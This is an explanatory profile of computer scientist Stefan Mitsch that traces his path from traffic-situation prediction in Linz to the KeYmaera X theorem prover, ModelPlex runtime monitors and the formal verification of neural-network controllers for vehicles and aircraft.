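# Stefan Mitsch: from Linz to Carnegie Mellon to DePaul University

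## Who is Stefan Mitsch, and how did he get from Linz to Pittsburgh?

Stefan Mitsch is an Austrian computer scientist who uses mathematical proof to show that the software controlling cars, trains, aircraft and robots is safe. Since September 2023 he has been an associate professor at DePaul University in Chicago. Before that he spent more than a decade at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he helped to build KeYmaera X, a program for writing and checking such proofs. He came to proof fairly late. His early research was on sensor networks in factories, and then on software that helps the staff of a motorway control room see trouble coming. Mitsch, in his *Curriculum Vitae*, gives these dates:

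| Years | Place | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | Upper Austria University of Applied Sciences, Hagenberg | Diploma student, software engineering |
| 2004–2009 | Hagenberg | Researcher (and lecturer, 2005–2012) |
| 2006–2011 | Johannes Kepler University Linz | Doctoral student, on the staff from April 2009 |
| July–October 2011 | Carnegie Mellon University | Marshall Plan scholar |
| January–October 2012 | Linz | Postdoctoral fellow |
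| November 2012–July 2023 | Carnegie Mellon | Postdoctoral fellow, later systems scientist |
| Since September 2023 | DePaul University | Associate professor |

### Hagenberg

Mitsch wrote his diploma thesis on how to measure the performance of Java programs remotely while they run on mobile devices. His adviser, Werner Kurschl, remained his regular co-author for the rest of the decade. In August 2004 Mitsch joined the university's research company, where his first project, MOSES, concerned the safety of maintenance workers in industrial plants. These workers need clearance before they start on a piece of equipment. MOSES was a mobile system that identified the plant component in front of the worker, guided the job and tracked its progress.

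In 2007 he worked on the Plant Safety System, which was meant to locate people and equipment during an accident on an industrial site. His part was positioning with wireless sensor networks, made up of many small radio nodes spread over the plant. He and Kurschl acknowledged how hard this was in the title of one of their 2008 papers, "Large-Scale Industrial Positioning and Location Tracking—Are we There Yet?" He also worked on speech interfaces for television sports journalists and on sensors for assisted living at home.

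These were ordinary engineering projects. Two of them resemble his later work in that they were about keeping people safe around machines, but the CV mentions no proofs in any of them.

### Predicting traffic in words

Mitsch had begun a doctorate at Linz in 2006, alongside the Hagenberg job, with Werner Retschitzegger and Wieland Schwinger as advisers. In April 2009 he moved there to work on BeAware!, a project on situation awareness for road traffic management, which the Austrian Research Promotion Agency funded until March 2011. Situation awareness means knowing what is going on well enough to anticipate what comes next. Control-room operators often lack it. *Towards Modeling Dynamic Behavior with Integrated Qualitative Spatial Relations*, a 2011 talk by Mitsch, Retschitzegger and Schwinger, lists the reasons: the relevant objects are scattered over a wide area, the operator can observe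 only some of them, and there is too much information.

BeAware! was a software framework for such control rooms. It was built around an ontology, a formal catalogue of kinds of objects and the relations that can hold between them. The software could use this to spot situations in incoming traffic reports, such as "wrong-way driver heads towards road works", and alert the operator. Mitsch worked on the next step, forecasting how a situation would develop.

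*Situation Prediction Nets*, a 2010 paper that Mitsch wrote with Baumgartner, Gottesheim and his two advisers, describes a forecasting method that does not start from positions and speeds, because traffic data are vague and change fast, and reliable numbers are hard to get. Some of the traffic reports came from motorists phoning a call centre.

So the group described each scene with small fixed vocabularies, called calculi. One has five terms for how the areas of two objects relate: they are apart, they partly overlap, the first lies inside the second, the second lies inside the first, or they coincide. Another grades distance as very close, close, far or very far. A third covers orientation, such as whether two objects face each other.

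Each vocabulary has a graph that specifies which relations can change directly into which others. "Far" can become "close" or "very far", but it can become "very close" only by passing through "close". To predict, the software starts from the present relations and follows the graph's edges. For example, suppose a wrong-way driver is apart from some road works and far from them. The two can stay apart or begin to overlap, and the distance can stay far, become close or become very far. That gives six combinations, five of which change the scene, and each of those five has its own successors. Following them all produces all 5 × 4 = 20 combinations, including nonsensical ones such as road works inside a car.

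The 2010 paper addressed this by turning the graphs into Petri nets. A Petri net is a diagram of places, tokens that sit in the places, and transitions that move the tokens when certain conditions hold. In a situation prediction net, each relation is a place, and each edge of the graph becomes two transitions, one for each direction. A token stands for a pair of objects and carries data about them, such as their size and speed. If the token for "wrong-way driver, road works" starts in the places for "apart" and "far", firing the transitions generates the possible future situations.

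The conditions on the transitions rule out impossible futures. Some depend on the objects. For example, nothing else on the road can enter the area of a car, so the transition that would put the road works inside the driver's car stays disabled. Others connect the vocabularies. Where motion is continuous, two objects must be very close before they can overlap, so the transition from "apart" to "partly overlapping" is enabled only when they are "very close". Lookup tables then give the remaining transitions rough labels, such as "soon" if both objects move fast, or a high probability if they are heading towards each other.

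The team tried this on four weeks of data from Austrian motorways, with 3,563 traffic objects. For the wrong-way driver near road works, the conditions on objects cut the predicted scenes from 20 to 16, and the connections between vocabularies cut them to 7. The count fell from 20 to 9 for two neighbouring traffic jams and from 20 to 11 for snow in an area of road works, but the conditions on objects alone removed no scenes in either case.

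The results are harder to judge as forecasts. The net gave two jams a higher probability of merging than of drifting apart, and they merged about 90 minutes later. The wrong-way driver entered the road works ten minutes after detection, which the net had rated the most likely outcome, but then got past them safely, which it had rated improbable. One improbable event doesn't show that the probabilities were wrong, but the data could hardly have confirmed them either. The whole set contained only ten such wrong-way situations and two cases of snow, and updates were so infrequent that the team saw few situations unfold. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledged that they needed more observations.

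### The thesis and its date

Mitsch's doctoral thesis, *Towards Qualitative Prediction of Situation Evolution in Dynamic Spatial Systems*, belongs to this line of work. A dynamic spatial system, in the sense that Mitsch (2015) and three co-authors later adopted, is one that people can describe mainly by how its spatial states evolve, and road traffic is a good example. The problem behind the thesis comes out most plainly in the paper he presented with his advisers in Brussels a month before its date. There Mitsch and colleagues objected that each vocabulary covers one aspect of space in isolation, which leaves the dependencies between vocabularies implicit. The 2010 nets already contained a few of these dependencies, "very close before overlapping" among them. The 2011 paper treated them more generally, by joining several vocabularies in what the three called combined dominance spaces. (A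 dominance space also records which of two neighbouring relations holds at the exact instant of the change.)

Mitsch's thesis is dated December 2011, and his doctoral studies ended that same month, according to his CV. Some biographies, including the one printed with the conference abstract Mitsch (2018), *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover*, give 2012 for the doctorate, probably because of the ceremony, which the CV dates to that year. He received his doctorate *sub auspiciis Praesidentis rei publicae* ("under the auspices of the President of the Republic"), Austria's highest distinction for a doctorate. It requires top results from upper secondary school through the final doctoral examination, and the Federal President presents the graduate with a ring at the ceremony.

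### Four months in Pittsburgh

Mitsch had begun a new line of work before he finished his thesis. From July to October 2011, he visited Carnegie Mellon on a scholarship from the Austrian Marshall Plan Foundation. André Platzer worked there on a logic for reasoning about machines in motion. The foundation's *The Scholarship Papers 2011* lists Mitsch's report on his stay. Judging by its title, the report dealt with how to model and verify "Continuous Object Behavior and Discrete Control Actions" in systems for situation awareness. This topic combined Platzer's subject with the situation awareness Mitsch brought from Linz.

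The collaboration's first conference paper, *Towards Formal Verification of Freeway Traffic Control* (Mitsch, Loos and Platzer, 2012), appeared in April 2012 and addressed a problem from the same control rooms. (Sarah Loos, a member of Platzer's group, had previously worked on a proof that cars with adaptive cruise control cannot collide.) A traffic centre usually displays speed limits on signs and relies on drivers to comply. The paper studied a centre that sends its limits directly to the car, whose controller then applies them.

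That arrangement is a cyber-physical system, meaning that software controls something physical. Its mathematical model is a hybrid system, which combines discrete software decisions ("brake now", "set the limit to 50") with continuous motion described by differential equations. Here the equations are $x' = v$ and $v' = a$, where velocity $v$ is the rate of change of position $x$, and acceleration $a$ is the rate of change of velocity.

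The model runs in a loop. In each round, the car's controller picks an acceleration, and the traffic centre either keeps the old speed limit or chooses a new one and the point on the road where it begins. The car then moves for at most $\varepsilon$ seconds before the next round starts. The constant $\varepsilon$ covers all delays from sensing, computing and communicating. The model allows any acceleration or speed limit that passes certain tests, and it always allows braking.

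To state what they wanted to prove, the authors used Platzer's differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for stating and proving what a hybrid system will always do or can do. If $\alpha$ is a model and $\varphi$ a condition, then $[\alpha]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds in every state the model can reach, and $\langle\alpha\rangle\varphi$ means that it holds in at least one. With the variables renamed for readability, their first theorem is:

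$$\text{safe start} \rightarrow [\text{traffic model}]\,(x \ge x_{\text{limit}} \rightarrow v \le v_{\text{limit}})$$

The formula means that if the car starts safely, then in every run of the model it stays within the speed limit whenever it is past the point where the limit begins. A safe start means the car is already within the limit or still has room to brake down to it.

How much room does the traffic centre have to leave when it sets a new limit? With $b$ for braking power and $A$ for the greatest possible acceleration, the distance between the car and the start of the limit must be at least

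$$\frac{v^2 - v_{\text{limit}}^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b} + 1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon v\right).$$

The first term is the plain braking distance. The second allows for the worst case, in which the car accelerates as hard as it can until the new limit reaches it and then has to lose the extra speed.

The same bound applies if a camera in the car reads the limit off a road sign. For a car that must slow from 60 to 50 km/h, with a total delay of a tenth of a second, the paper gives a distance of about 8 metres under hard braking (the formula comes out nearer 7) and just over 26 metres under comfortable braking. The paper takes its example camera from a study that tested sign recognition on images 15 to 45 pixels wide. At 26 metres, a sign half a metre wide is only 12 pixels wide in that camera's image. The braking proof therefore implies a requirement on the camera,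 even though the camera is not part of the model.

They carried out the proofs in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X. Both are theorem provers, programs that check every step of a formal proof and can find some of the steps. People have to supply the rest, in particular the invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true through every round of the loop. The most complex freeway model took 11,758 automatic steps and 453 manual interactions. It includes a flag that marks a car as already alerted. They added the flag because they noticed that the centre could keep sending a car new limits forever, each starting a little closer to the car. Each limit was safe, but the car would have driven very strangely.

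The second half of the paper returns to the wrong-way driver. In its example, both cars travel at 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h. The first car needs 54 metres to stop, including a reaction time of a tenth of a second. Since the other car keeps coming, the warning has to arrive when the two are still 163 metres apart. Even then, the driver can only choose between being stationary at the moment of impact and having 2.7 seconds to change lanes. Mitsch and colleagues thought 163 metres would be difficult for a camera and concluded that, with the technology of the time, only a traffic centre or communication between cars could give the warning early enough.

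The 2010 answer was that a wrong-way driver would probably reach the road works soon. That prediction needs very little data, but it may be wrong. The 2012 answer is a distance in metres that holds for every possible run of the model. It applies to a real car only if the car fits the model, which assumes a single car on a straight lane with no lane changes, a controller that respects the limits, and correct bounds on braking, acceleration and delay. If the real delay is longer than $\varepsilon$, for example, the theorem no longer applies to the car. Mitsch said bluntly in 2018 that "all bets are off" when the real system does not fit the model.

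After the scholarship, he returned to Linz as a postdoctoral fellow for most of 2012, then joined Carnegie Mellon in November. He continued some of his earlier work after the move. His CV lists him on an Austrian traffic-management project until January 2014, and he co-wrote the 2015 survey, which covers both qualitative and hybrid reasoning, with his two Linz advisers and Platzer.

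## What did he build at Carnegie Mellon?

In Pittsburgh, Mitsch worked mostly on KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, and ModelPlex, a method for checking that a running machine still behaves like the model in its safety proof. He developed both with Platzer, whose Logical Systems Lab he joined as a postdoctoral fellow in November 2012.

The European Union then gave him a Marie Curie fellowship, which he held jointly at Carnegie Mellon and Linz from February 2014 to January 2015 and from May 2015 to April 2016. He spent the three months in between as an ordinary postdoc. He became a systems scientist in May 2016 and a senior systems scientist in July 2022, and left that post in July 2023. Both are research-faculty titles. In his CV, Mitsch equates them with assistant and associate professor, but he lists only one lecture course at Carnegie Mellon, in autumn 2022.

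The fellowship paid for Sphinx, a project on fitting proof into ordinary engineering. *A Retrospective on Developing Hybrid System Provers in the KeYmaera Family* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2020) describes how engineers can use the Sphinx software to draw a hybrid system as a diagram or write it as text. Sphinx then passes the statements that need proof to KeYmaera. Mitsch also studied how to change a verified model without restarting the proof, since even a modest change could force KeYmaera users to redo long stretches of it by hand. From 2015 to 2020 he led a related Austrian-funded project on verifying the components of a system separately and then combining the results. His co-authors on that work were Andreas Müller, Platzer and his two former advisers in Linz.

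### KeYmaera X

A theorem prover is a program, so it can have bugs. Users soon notice a bug that stops it from finding a proof, but probably nobody will notice one that lets it accept a false statement, because the user gets the answer they were hoping for. In KeYmaera, the prover behind the freeway proofs, such a bug could have been in any of roughly 136,000 lines of code.

KeYmaera X, first released in April 2015, was a fresh start. Nathan Fulton, Mitsch, Jan-David Quesel, Marcus Völp and Platzer described it that year in *KeYmaera X*. They confined all the code that could make a proof wrong to a core of about 1,700 lines, which had grown to only about 2,000 by 2020.

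The core is small because it consists mostly of axioms, written as ordinary formulas of dL, and a rule for substituting into them. One axiom deals with choices:

$$[a \cup b]P \leftrightarrow [a]P \land [b]P$$

Here $a \cup b$ means that the system does either $a$ or $b$. The condition $P$ holds after every run of the choice exactly when it holds after every run of $a$ and after every run of $b$. Substituting "accelerate" for $a$, "brake" for $b$ and "no collision" for $P$ turns the axiom into a statement about a car, and the core checks that the substitution is legitimate. KeYmaera had no such general mechanism, so its rules relied on special-purpose code, including 2,413 lines for one rule for differential equations.

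Outside its core, KeYmaera X can be as complicated as its developers like. By 2020 it included about 400 tactics, small programs that search for proof steps. A tactic has to submit every step to the core, so a faulty one can waste time or get stuck but can't produce a false theorem.

Mitsch and Platzer (2017) give a simple example in *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE*, their paper on the prover's web interface. A woman stands on an escalator that moves up or stands still. She may step down one step, but only if her height $x$ is more than 1. Can she ever fall off the bottom, below height 0? The user suggests the invariant $x > 0$, and the tactics then have three things to prove:

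- She starts at a height of at least 2, so the invariant is true at the start.
- It stays true, because stepping down from above 1 leaves her above 0 and the escalator never takes her down.
- It is strong enough, because anyone above 0 has not fallen below 0.

KeYmaera X does all this automatically once it has the invariant. For harder problems, the user can click on part of a formula to see which steps apply there. The interface records these clicks as a tactic, which the user can edit and run again. Mitsch and Platzer had not yet run experiments on whether the design helped people, and their evidence was anecdotal, mainly from students and outside users.

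Users must still trust code beyond the small core. Proofs usually end in questions of real arithmetic, which KeYmaera X sends to outside programs such as Mathematica. The kernel is about 7,000 lines long, including the parser and the code that connects to these programs but not the programs themselves. Mitsch was later a co-investigator on a project that aimed, among other things, to bring sound real arithmetic into the core.

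In the 2020 retrospective, he and Platzer compared KeYmaera, KeYmaera X and KeYmaeraD, an experimental prover from 2011. Their main lesson was that simplicity works best, and that favouring speed over soundness backfires in the long run. Some of this came from their own experience with parallel proof search. KeYmaeraD was good at trying many proofs in parallel, and early versions of KeYmaera X copied the idea. But when a parallel search failed, the developers often could not reproduce the failure to find its cause, so they went back to running tactics one after another.

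Because the core was small, they needed only a minor change to add differential game logic (dGL), which extends dL to two players with opposing goals, such as a controller and its environment. However, KeYmaera X users can't easily stop an automatic search halfway, fix something by hand and let it continue, as KeYmaera users could.

Mitsch and Platzer do not say who wrote which part of the prover, but the author lists give some indication. The 2015 paper lists five authors, with Fulton first, while the papers on the interface and on ModelPlex list only Mitsch and Platzer.

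### ModelPlex

As with the freeway proofs, a theorem about a model car applies to a real car only if the real one fits the model. Nobody can prove in advance that a machine will always fit its model, so *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016), the journal version of a 2014 conference paper, tests the fit while the machine is running. As long as the tests succeed, the theorem applies to the current run. When a test fails, a safe fallback takes over, such as braking.

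What should the tests look for? The obvious candidate is the safety condition itself, but a monitor that detects a collision is too late to prevent it. ModelPlex compares two successive states instead. If $x$ stands for the earlier values and $x^+$ for the later ones, the condition to test is

$$\langle \text{model} \rangle\,(x = x^+),$$

which means that the model has at least one run from the earlier state to the later one.

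An on-board computer can't easily evaluate this formula, because it contains loops and differential equations. KeYmaera X therefore tries to prove it beforehand. The proof can't be completed at that stage, because it depends on measurements that nobody has taken yet, but it reduces the formula to arithmetic on $x$ and $x^+$. This arithmetic is the monitor. Plugging in the measured numbers completes the proof for one step of one actual run. For the 2012 freeway model, KeYmaera X took about two seconds to derive a controller monitor with 163 arithmetic and logical operations. The monitor from the older prover had 2,452.

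For example, a car is driving at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It brakes at 5 m/s², can accelerate at 2 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. If it brakes now, it needs $10^2/(2 \cdot 5) = 10$ metres to stop. If it accelerates for another 0.1 seconds, it covers 1.01 metres, reaches 10.2 m/s and then needs 10.40 metres to stop, for a total of 11.41 metres. The verified model therefore allows the car to accelerate only if at least 11.41 metres of road are free. The freeway formula gives the same result for a speed limit of zero.

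Now suppose that 11 metres are free and the car's software issues a command to accelerate. The *controller monitor* checks each command before it reaches the engine. It rejects this one, and the car brakes instead, stopping with a metre to spare. The safety proof does not depend on the software, so it holds however unreliable the software is.

The *model monitor* checks whether the car's motion fits the model's physics. After 0.1 seconds of braking, the model car has slowed to 9.5 m/s. If the real car's speedometer shows 9.8, no run of the model matches that reading, so the monitor raises an alarm. Perhaps the road is icy. The alarm is correct but doesn't help much, because the car is already braking. At its actual deceleration of 2 m/s², the car would need 25 metres to stop. It has only 11, so it hits the obstacle at about 7.5 m/s.

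Mitsch and Platzer therefore added a *prediction monitor*, which allows for a limited error in the physics before the car acts. With 11.5 metres free, the controller monitor would permit acceleration. But if the engine might deliver 2.5 m/s² instead of 2, the car could need 11.52 metres, so the prediction monitor blocks the acceleration. This works only for errors within a bound that the engineers choose beforehand, and a generous bound requires the car to keep more distance. To be safe on ice, the model would have to assume braking of only 2 m/s², and the car would need more than 25 metres of free road at this speed even on a dry day.

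They tested the controller and model monitors on a simulated water tank. When the controller commanded too much inflow, the controller monitor rejected the command and the fallback drained the tank. Later, slightly more water flowed in than the controller had commanded. The controller monitor could not detect this because the command itself was fine, but the model monitor detected it at the next check. The error was small enough for the fallback to prevent an overflow.

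Engineers had been switching to a trusted controller in emergencies since the 1990s, using a design known as Simplex. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex differs from Simplex by deriving its monitors from the verified model, proving them correct and checking the whole model, including the physics.

### When the sensors or the model are wrong

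The model monitor in the car example assumes that the speedometer is exact. Real sensors never are, so a monitor that requires exactly 9.5 m/s would raise an alarm almost every round. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) instead assume that each reading is within a known distance of the true value. Their monitor checks whether any possible true values within that distance of the two readings would fit the model.

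If the speedometer can be off by 0.1 m/s, a reading of 10 means a true speed between 9.9 and 10.1. After 0.1 seconds of braking, the true speed is between 9.4 and 9.6, and the next reading can be anything from 9.3 to 9.7, so a reading of 9.8 still triggers the alarm. Because its choice must be safe for every speed the car might have, the controller also now needs 11.63 metres instead of 11.41 before it can accelerate.

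A monitor that compares only neighbouring readings can miss a gradual drift, because each step may be small enough to pass. In one of the paper's examples, an aircraft monitors another plane that should be flying at constant speed. The speed drifts for two readings, and the monitor raises an alarm only at the third, when the jump is too large. Keeping a running estimate of where the true value can still lie reveals the drift earlier.

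The theorems don't cover a broken sensor whose error exceeds its specified limit. Mitsch and Platzer leave that case to other software that compares several sensors and removes outliers. Late detection is harder to fix. A bad command does no harm if the monitor catches it before it reaches the motors, but a physical deviation that has already happened can't be undone. Their theorem for this case shows only that the fallback would have kept the system safe if it had stepped in when the deviation began.

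ModelPlex monitors can also miss a danger that the model leaves out, because they check only quantities that appear in the model. If the model contains one obstacle and a pedestrian steps out from the side, every reading can match the model while the car drives towards the pedestrian.

### Robots, aircraft and executable code

The earliest main application was a robot that drives among people and other moving obstacles. In 2013 Mitsch, Khalil Ghorbal and Platzer proved that the robot never hits anything while it is moving. Someone walking into a stopped robot doesn't violate the theorem. In a stronger version, the robot also leaves the other party enough room to avoid the collision. David Vogelbacher, who had written his bachelor's thesis on the subject under Mitsch, joined them for a 2017 article that added navigation. In the ModelPlex tests, the controller monitor generated from the 2013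 robot model had 108 operations.

Mitsch joined a larger team late in its work on ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that advises pilots to climb or descend when another plane comes too close. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin was the first author of both the original 2015 paper and the 2017 journal version, but Mitsch co-wrote only the second. The team worked out the positions and speeds from which a given piece of advice is safe and proved the result. They then compared it with the actual system's advice and found disagreements that its developers needed to look at, so the proofs did not certify ACAS X as a whole.

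A ModelPlex monitor is a formula about exact real numbers, but a computer runs machine code and rounds. Near the limit of 11.41 metres, a rounding error could let the car take an action that the monitor should reject. VeriPhy, from 2018, prevents this by storing each quantity as an interval that is certain to contain the true value and approving an action only if the worst case in the interval passes. Rounding can still cause it to reject a safe action.

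Rose Bohrer was the first author, and Yong Kiam Tan, Mitsch, Magnus Myreen and Platzer were co-authors. According to the project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, the safety proof of the model comes from KeYmaera X, and the proofs about intervals come from Isabelle/HOL, another theorem prover. A compiler with its own correctness proof produces the machine code. In 2019 Bohrer, Tan, Mitsch, Andrew Sogokon and Platzer followed this up with a ground robot that drives from one waypoint to the next.

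Researchers outside the group have built on this work. In 2026 Daisuke Ishii of the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology applied it to Autoware, an open-source platform for self-driving cars. Ishii (2026) notes in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* that earlier uses of ModelPlex on autonomous vehicles had run only in simple simulators. He adapted the 2019 waypoint model because a direct model of Autoware's controller contains trigonometric functions that make proofs in KeYmaera X difficult. He proved that, in the simpler model, the vehicle stays close to its planned path and can reach its target.

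Ishii then wrote a monitor by hand, following the ModelPlex idea, and ran it on recordings of simulated drives to check how closely Autoware fits the model. The vehicle came within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres of its target positions and 0.8 m/s of its target speeds. Because the monitor ran only after each drive had ended, it could not trigger a fallback.

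## How does his work keep a learned controller safe?

Engineers train a learned controller, usually a neural network, instead of programming it by hand. It can drive more smoothly than a hand-written one, but its behaviour depends on thousands of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody can work out its rules by reading them. On its web page, ProVE-Lab, Mitsch's research group at DePaul, calls such components "poorly understood". It says researchers have to guarantee the safety of components they have not verified, and also have to check the models they use for this against reality.

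Mitsch (2024), in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, adds that a network's safety also depends on the situation in which it acts. The command "accelerate" is safe on an empty road but dangerous behind a stationary lorry. Open-loop tools, which analyse the network in isolation, can handle fairly large networks but can't distinguish these two cases. Closed-loop tools analyse the network together with the vehicle, but Mitsch writes that in practice their approximations limit the guarantee to a few seconds, which is of little use for a flight of several hours.

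DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded some of this research. Its *Assured Autonomy* programme page describes current machine learning as "inherently unpredictable" and without the mathematics needed for guarantees. Mitsch worked on one of the programme's projects, ExACT, from July 2018 to January 2023. HRL Laboratories' *The ExACT Tools for Safe Autonomy* (2018) describes the plan to prove a vehicle safe under stated assumptions, such as those about tyres and road friction, and then monitor those assumptions during the drive. DARPA paid for the safety net described next and for some of the work on KeYmaera X, Fulton and colleagues' prover. Most of the later papers had other sponsors, including the US Federal Railroad Administration.

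### Guarding the network while it runs

The least demanding solution is to let the network issue any command and check each one. Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues did this in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers* (2021) for the Polaris MRZR, an off-road vehicle that the US Army had equipped to drive itself. The vehicle's existing path-following software was slow, and users found it "somewhat robotic". The team wanted to replace it with a neural network that steers between waypoints, each of which has a location, a heading, a speed limit and an error margin.

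To check commands, they had to know from which states the vehicle can still reach its waypoint. They first used ordinary coordinates for position and velocity, but the formulas were so large that attempts to simplify them in Mathematica took hours. They then described the vehicle by the centers of two circles, the one it follows when steering as far left as it can and the one it follows when steering as far right. Together, these two points determine where the vehicle is and which way it faces.

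The waypoint also has two such points, and the vehicle has arrived when each of its points is within $2\varepsilon$ of the waypoint's corresponding point. One of the paper's illustrations uses a turning radius of 5 metres and an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.17. With these values, the vehicle can arrive up to 34 centimetres from the waypoint if its heading is right, or up to about 4 degrees off its heading if its position is exact.

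In KeYmaera X, the team proved that a safe action always leads to another safe state, and that every safe state has at least one safe action until the vehicle arrives. The proof took several person-months and was, as far as they knew, the largest safety proof done in KeYmaera X. ModelPlex then turned the result into a monitor that replaces unsafe commands with safe ones.

In a simple simulation, the network reached over 99% of randomly chosen feasible waypoints, and the safety net worked there too. But the real MRZR responded more slowly and less accurately than the simulated one, so the team retrained the network in a much more realistic simulation. The Army's evaluators liked the retrained network, reporting that it kept closer to the planned path than the old software and felt like a student driver, though it sometimes accelerated too hard. The safety net could not be part of that test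 because its proof assumes that steering takes effect instantly, and the real MRZR is too far from that model for the guarantee to apply.

A guard can also be too strict. The team's first definition of a feasible waypoint ruled out too many of the waypoints the vehicle's planner produced, so they relaxed the definition and redid the proof. They suspected that even the new version was stricter than necessary, because networks trained without it learned to drive more boldly, but had not proved it. In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-Following for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2021) addressed the problem differently, with a monitor that checks short-term and long-term safety at the same time and tolerates a brief loss of long-term safety if the vehicle then recovers.

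### Turning the monitor into a reward

A network is of little use if the guard constantly overrules it, so it would be better to train the network so that the guard seldom has to step in. Mitsch and Marian Qian, then a student at Carnegie Mellon, worked on this in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In reinforcement learning, a network tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called the reward after each one. Training adjusts the network to collect as much reward as possible. Designers usually write the reward function by hand and have to balance safety against speed, comfort and energy use. Qian and Mitsch instead derived the safety part of the reward from a verified model.

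A monitor only gives a yes or a no, which is not much to learn from. A car that is one centimetre too close gets the same answer as one that is 50 metres too close. Qian and Mitsch therefore replaced each comparison in the monitor with its margin:

$$Q(\theta \ge 0) = \theta, \qquad Q(\varphi \land \psi) = \min(Q(\varphi), Q(\psi)), \qquad Q(\varphi \lor \psi) = \max(Q(\varphi), Q(\psi))$$

Here $\theta$ is any quantity that has to be at least zero, such as the distance still to spare. The score for an "and" is the smallest margin among its parts, and the score for an "or" is the largest. An equation that holds is left out of the minimum, while one that fails counts as minus the size of the error. The monitor accepts an action if its score is positive and rejects it if the score is negative.

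Their test model uses the same braking formula as the 2012 freeway proof. Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) in an 80 km/h zone and approaching a 40 km/h zone. It can accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. By the formula, the car needs 50.1 metres to slow to 40 km/h.

- With 60 metres left, the network chooses to accelerate at 1 m/s². The car has 9.9 metres to spare, is 2.2 m/s below the current limit, and is 2 m/s² below its greatest acceleration. The smallest of these numbers is 2, so the score is 2.
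- With 45 metres left, the model allows only full braking, at −3 m/s². A command of +1 misses this by 4, so the score is −4.

The example also shows a weakness, since the minimum compares metres with metres per second. Qian and Mitsch let designers rescale parts of the score as long as its sign stays the same. For example, exceeding the speed limit by 2 m/s can count as −8 instead of −2. In the basic version, the score affects the reward only when the monitor rejects an action, because a bonus for extra safety margin might teach the car to drive too slowly.

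They trained simulated cars on a road with limits of 50, 80, 40 and 50 km/h. Training settled after about 3,000 epochs (rounds of training) with a hand-written reward and about 1,250 with the basic monitor-based reward. The two runs also used different learning rates (how much each step changes the network), so the reward may not explain the whole difference. Cars trained with the monitor generally stayed further below the limit, but some still broke it where the limit dropped.

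A reward alone therefore does not guarantee safety. If the penalty for a violation is too low, the controller can earn more reward overall by briefly breaking a safety requirement, as Qian and Mitsch saw in their experiments. Good behaviour in the situations that came up in training also does not prove that the controller will behave well in others. They suggest adding a guard for the violations that remain.

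### Proving the network itself

The most demanding option is to prove before deployment that the network never issues an unsafe command. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) do this in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* using a control envelope, the set of all control actions proven safe in each situation. A controller may choose any action in the envelope, so if every output of a network lies inside it, the safety proof also covers the network. Samuel Teuber, the first author, wrote his master's thesis on this idea in 2022, with Mitsch as a mentor.

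The method takes two formulas from the dL proof. One is the invariant $I(x)$, which for a car approaching an obstacle means that it can still stop in time. The other is the ModelPlex controller monitor $M(x, u)$, which means that the envelope allows action $u$ in state $x$. If $g$ is the network, so that $g(x)$ is its output in state $x$, the condition to prove is

$$I(x) \rightarrow M(x, g(x)) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

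In the braking example from Carnegie Mellon, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 11.41 metres of free road to accelerate safely, so the network must not accelerate with only 11. The condition requires the network to accelerate only with enough free road at every combination of speed and distance from which the car can still stop, including those that never came up in training.

Open-loop tools can check the condition because it concerns only one decision. The resulting guarantee still has no time limit, because the dL proof ensures that the invariant holds from each decision to the next as long as the network picks its actions from the envelope. Closed-loop tools have to follow the motion itself, and their errors make such a guarantee harder to obtain.

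Another practical obstacle was that braking distances contain squares of speeds, while the available network checkers accept only linear constraints. Mitsch and his co-authors developed an algorithm, Mosaic, that encloses each curve between straight pieces and passes these to an existing checker. Because the straight pieces only approximate the curve, some of the violations the checker reports may not be real. But the networks consist of ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Close to any given violation, such a network behaves like a linear function, so an exact solver can determine whether the violation is real.

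The main test used neural networks that other researchers had built for aircraft collision avoidance, in the style of ACAS X. Each network has 270 ReLUs and picks the next piece of advice for the pilot, with a separate network for each previous piece of advice. Teuber and colleagues examined eight of them for the case where the other aircraft flies level. The envelope came from the earlier ACAS X proofs. Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries, while a naive translation could have produced up to 39 trillion.

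Only two of the eight networks were safe, the ones for pilots whose last advice was "do not climb" or "do not descend". In one failure, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network reverses this to a descent at the same rate, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. For each of the six unsafe networks, the tool took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours to list all the regions in which the network fails. One network had 49,428 such regions. When the other aircraft was climbing or descending, the two safe networks also had failures.

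Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because rare gusts could make it fail. They discovered this only through verification.

Network size limits the method. According to the paper, 270 ReLUs was at the frontier in 2024 for properties that must hold for all inputs, and in the worst case each additional ReLU doubles the work. Some tools can handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but they check only tiny regions around particular inputs. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), describes a deeper conflict, which is that the complexity that makes learned robot controllers so capable also makes it hard to gain confidence in them. The method therefore suits compact networks with a narrow job,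 such as collision avoidance. Size matters much less for a runtime guard, which checks only the controller's commands.

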